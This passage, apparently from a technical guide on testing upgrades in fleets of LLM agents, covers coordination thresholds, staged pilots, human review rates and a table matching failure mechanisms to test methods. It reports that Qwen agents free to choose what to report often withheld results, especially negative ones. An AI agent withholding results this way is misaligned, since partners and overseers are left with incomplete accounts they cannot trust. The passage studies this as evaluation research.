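| Task | Predicted | Qwen3.5-9B, automatic | Qwen3.5-9B, free | GPT-6 Luna, automatic | GPT-6 Luna, free |
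|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden configuration | 6.1 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Fault in aircraft software | 10.9 | 12.9 | 29.2 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Physical law | 6.1 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

When Qwen agents were free to choose what to report, they often withheld results, especially the negative ones that would have let partners discard wrong answers. Across models and tasks, the less agents reported, the more partners they needed. A tester could correct for this by measuring what share of their results agents report. If they report only 40%, a predicted threshold of 6.1 partners becomes about 15.

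A second problem, which is harder to correct, is that testing agents one at a time can favour a setting that makes communication less useful to the group. With more reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna's agents converged on the same promising tests. In the aircraft task, the average number of different items they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3, and the threshold usually rose. Yet individual agents were at least as likely to finish the search, so someone testing them one at a time would have preferred the higher effort setting.

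For agents with more freedom than Baumann and Starnini's, the operator should test the calculation against a closed population of moderate size before using it to predict full deployment. Agreement would not guarantee that the calculation holds for the full fleet, but a large disagreement would show that it is incomplete.

### Testing in stages

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining several of these methods in sequence: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a limited pilot with extra safeguards, and finally monitored full deployment. If the evidence from one stage disagrees with evidence from the stage before, the operator should investigate before continuing. The paper also recommends repeating simulations and rewording prompts, since small changes can alter what a group does.

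These stages gradually increase the harm that a failure could cause, but they do not by themselves increase local density. A pilot that scatters copies across 5% of a fleet misses the same density effects as any other random rollout. Putting the same number of copies in whole communities would fix much of this problem.

Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor to allow for differences in real use. This is reasonable when failures grow roughly in proportion, but it works badly if the simulation stays below a threshold that real use crosses. The fleet described earlier fails on 1% of tasks below a 23% share and on 33% above it. A test at a 10% share, with a safety factor of five, would predict a failure rate of only 5% above the threshold.

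They warn that pilots may involve closer human oversight than full deployment will, which can hide coordination problems. The percolation model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a pilot upgrades a whole department in which each agent has eight partners, and reviewers catch 90% of errors before they reach the next agent. Each error then reaches 0.8 further copies on average, and outbreaks stop after about five copies. If reviewers catch only half of the errors after full deployment, each error reaches four further copies on average and can spread through much of the fleet. The pilot had already upgraded every agent in the department, but oversight kept it below the threshold. A late stage of the pilot should therefore reduce human review to the level planned for normal use, while keeping a way to stop the agents quickly.

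### Which method suits which threshold

No single method covers every mechanism, and the choice depends mostly on how copies affect each other.

| Mechanism | Method to start with | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Every member of a small group must be a copy | Upgrade whole groups | Knowing which agents form a group |
| Errors spread along chains of copies | Map the links and calculate the threshold, then upgrade whole communities | Knowing how often older agents pass errors on |
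| Agents wait for others to act | Measure the responses of new and older models, then check them in a closed population | Showing agents the same information as in normal use |
| Agents follow an established convention | Upgrade whole communities that already use it | Very few links to other communities |
| Copies compete for a shared resource | Measure the load per copy and calculate the total | Knowing the capacity and the normal load |

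Concentrating copies does not help reveal the last of these if the whole fleet uses the same resource. Upgrading 5% of the agents raises the load on the earlier server from 55% to about 58%, whether they belong to one department or to fifty. But if the operator moves a group of copies making up 5% of the fleet to a separate server with 5% of the capacity, that server receives 110% of the requests it can handle, because each copy sends twice as many as an older agent. The overload that full deployment would cause then appears during the test.
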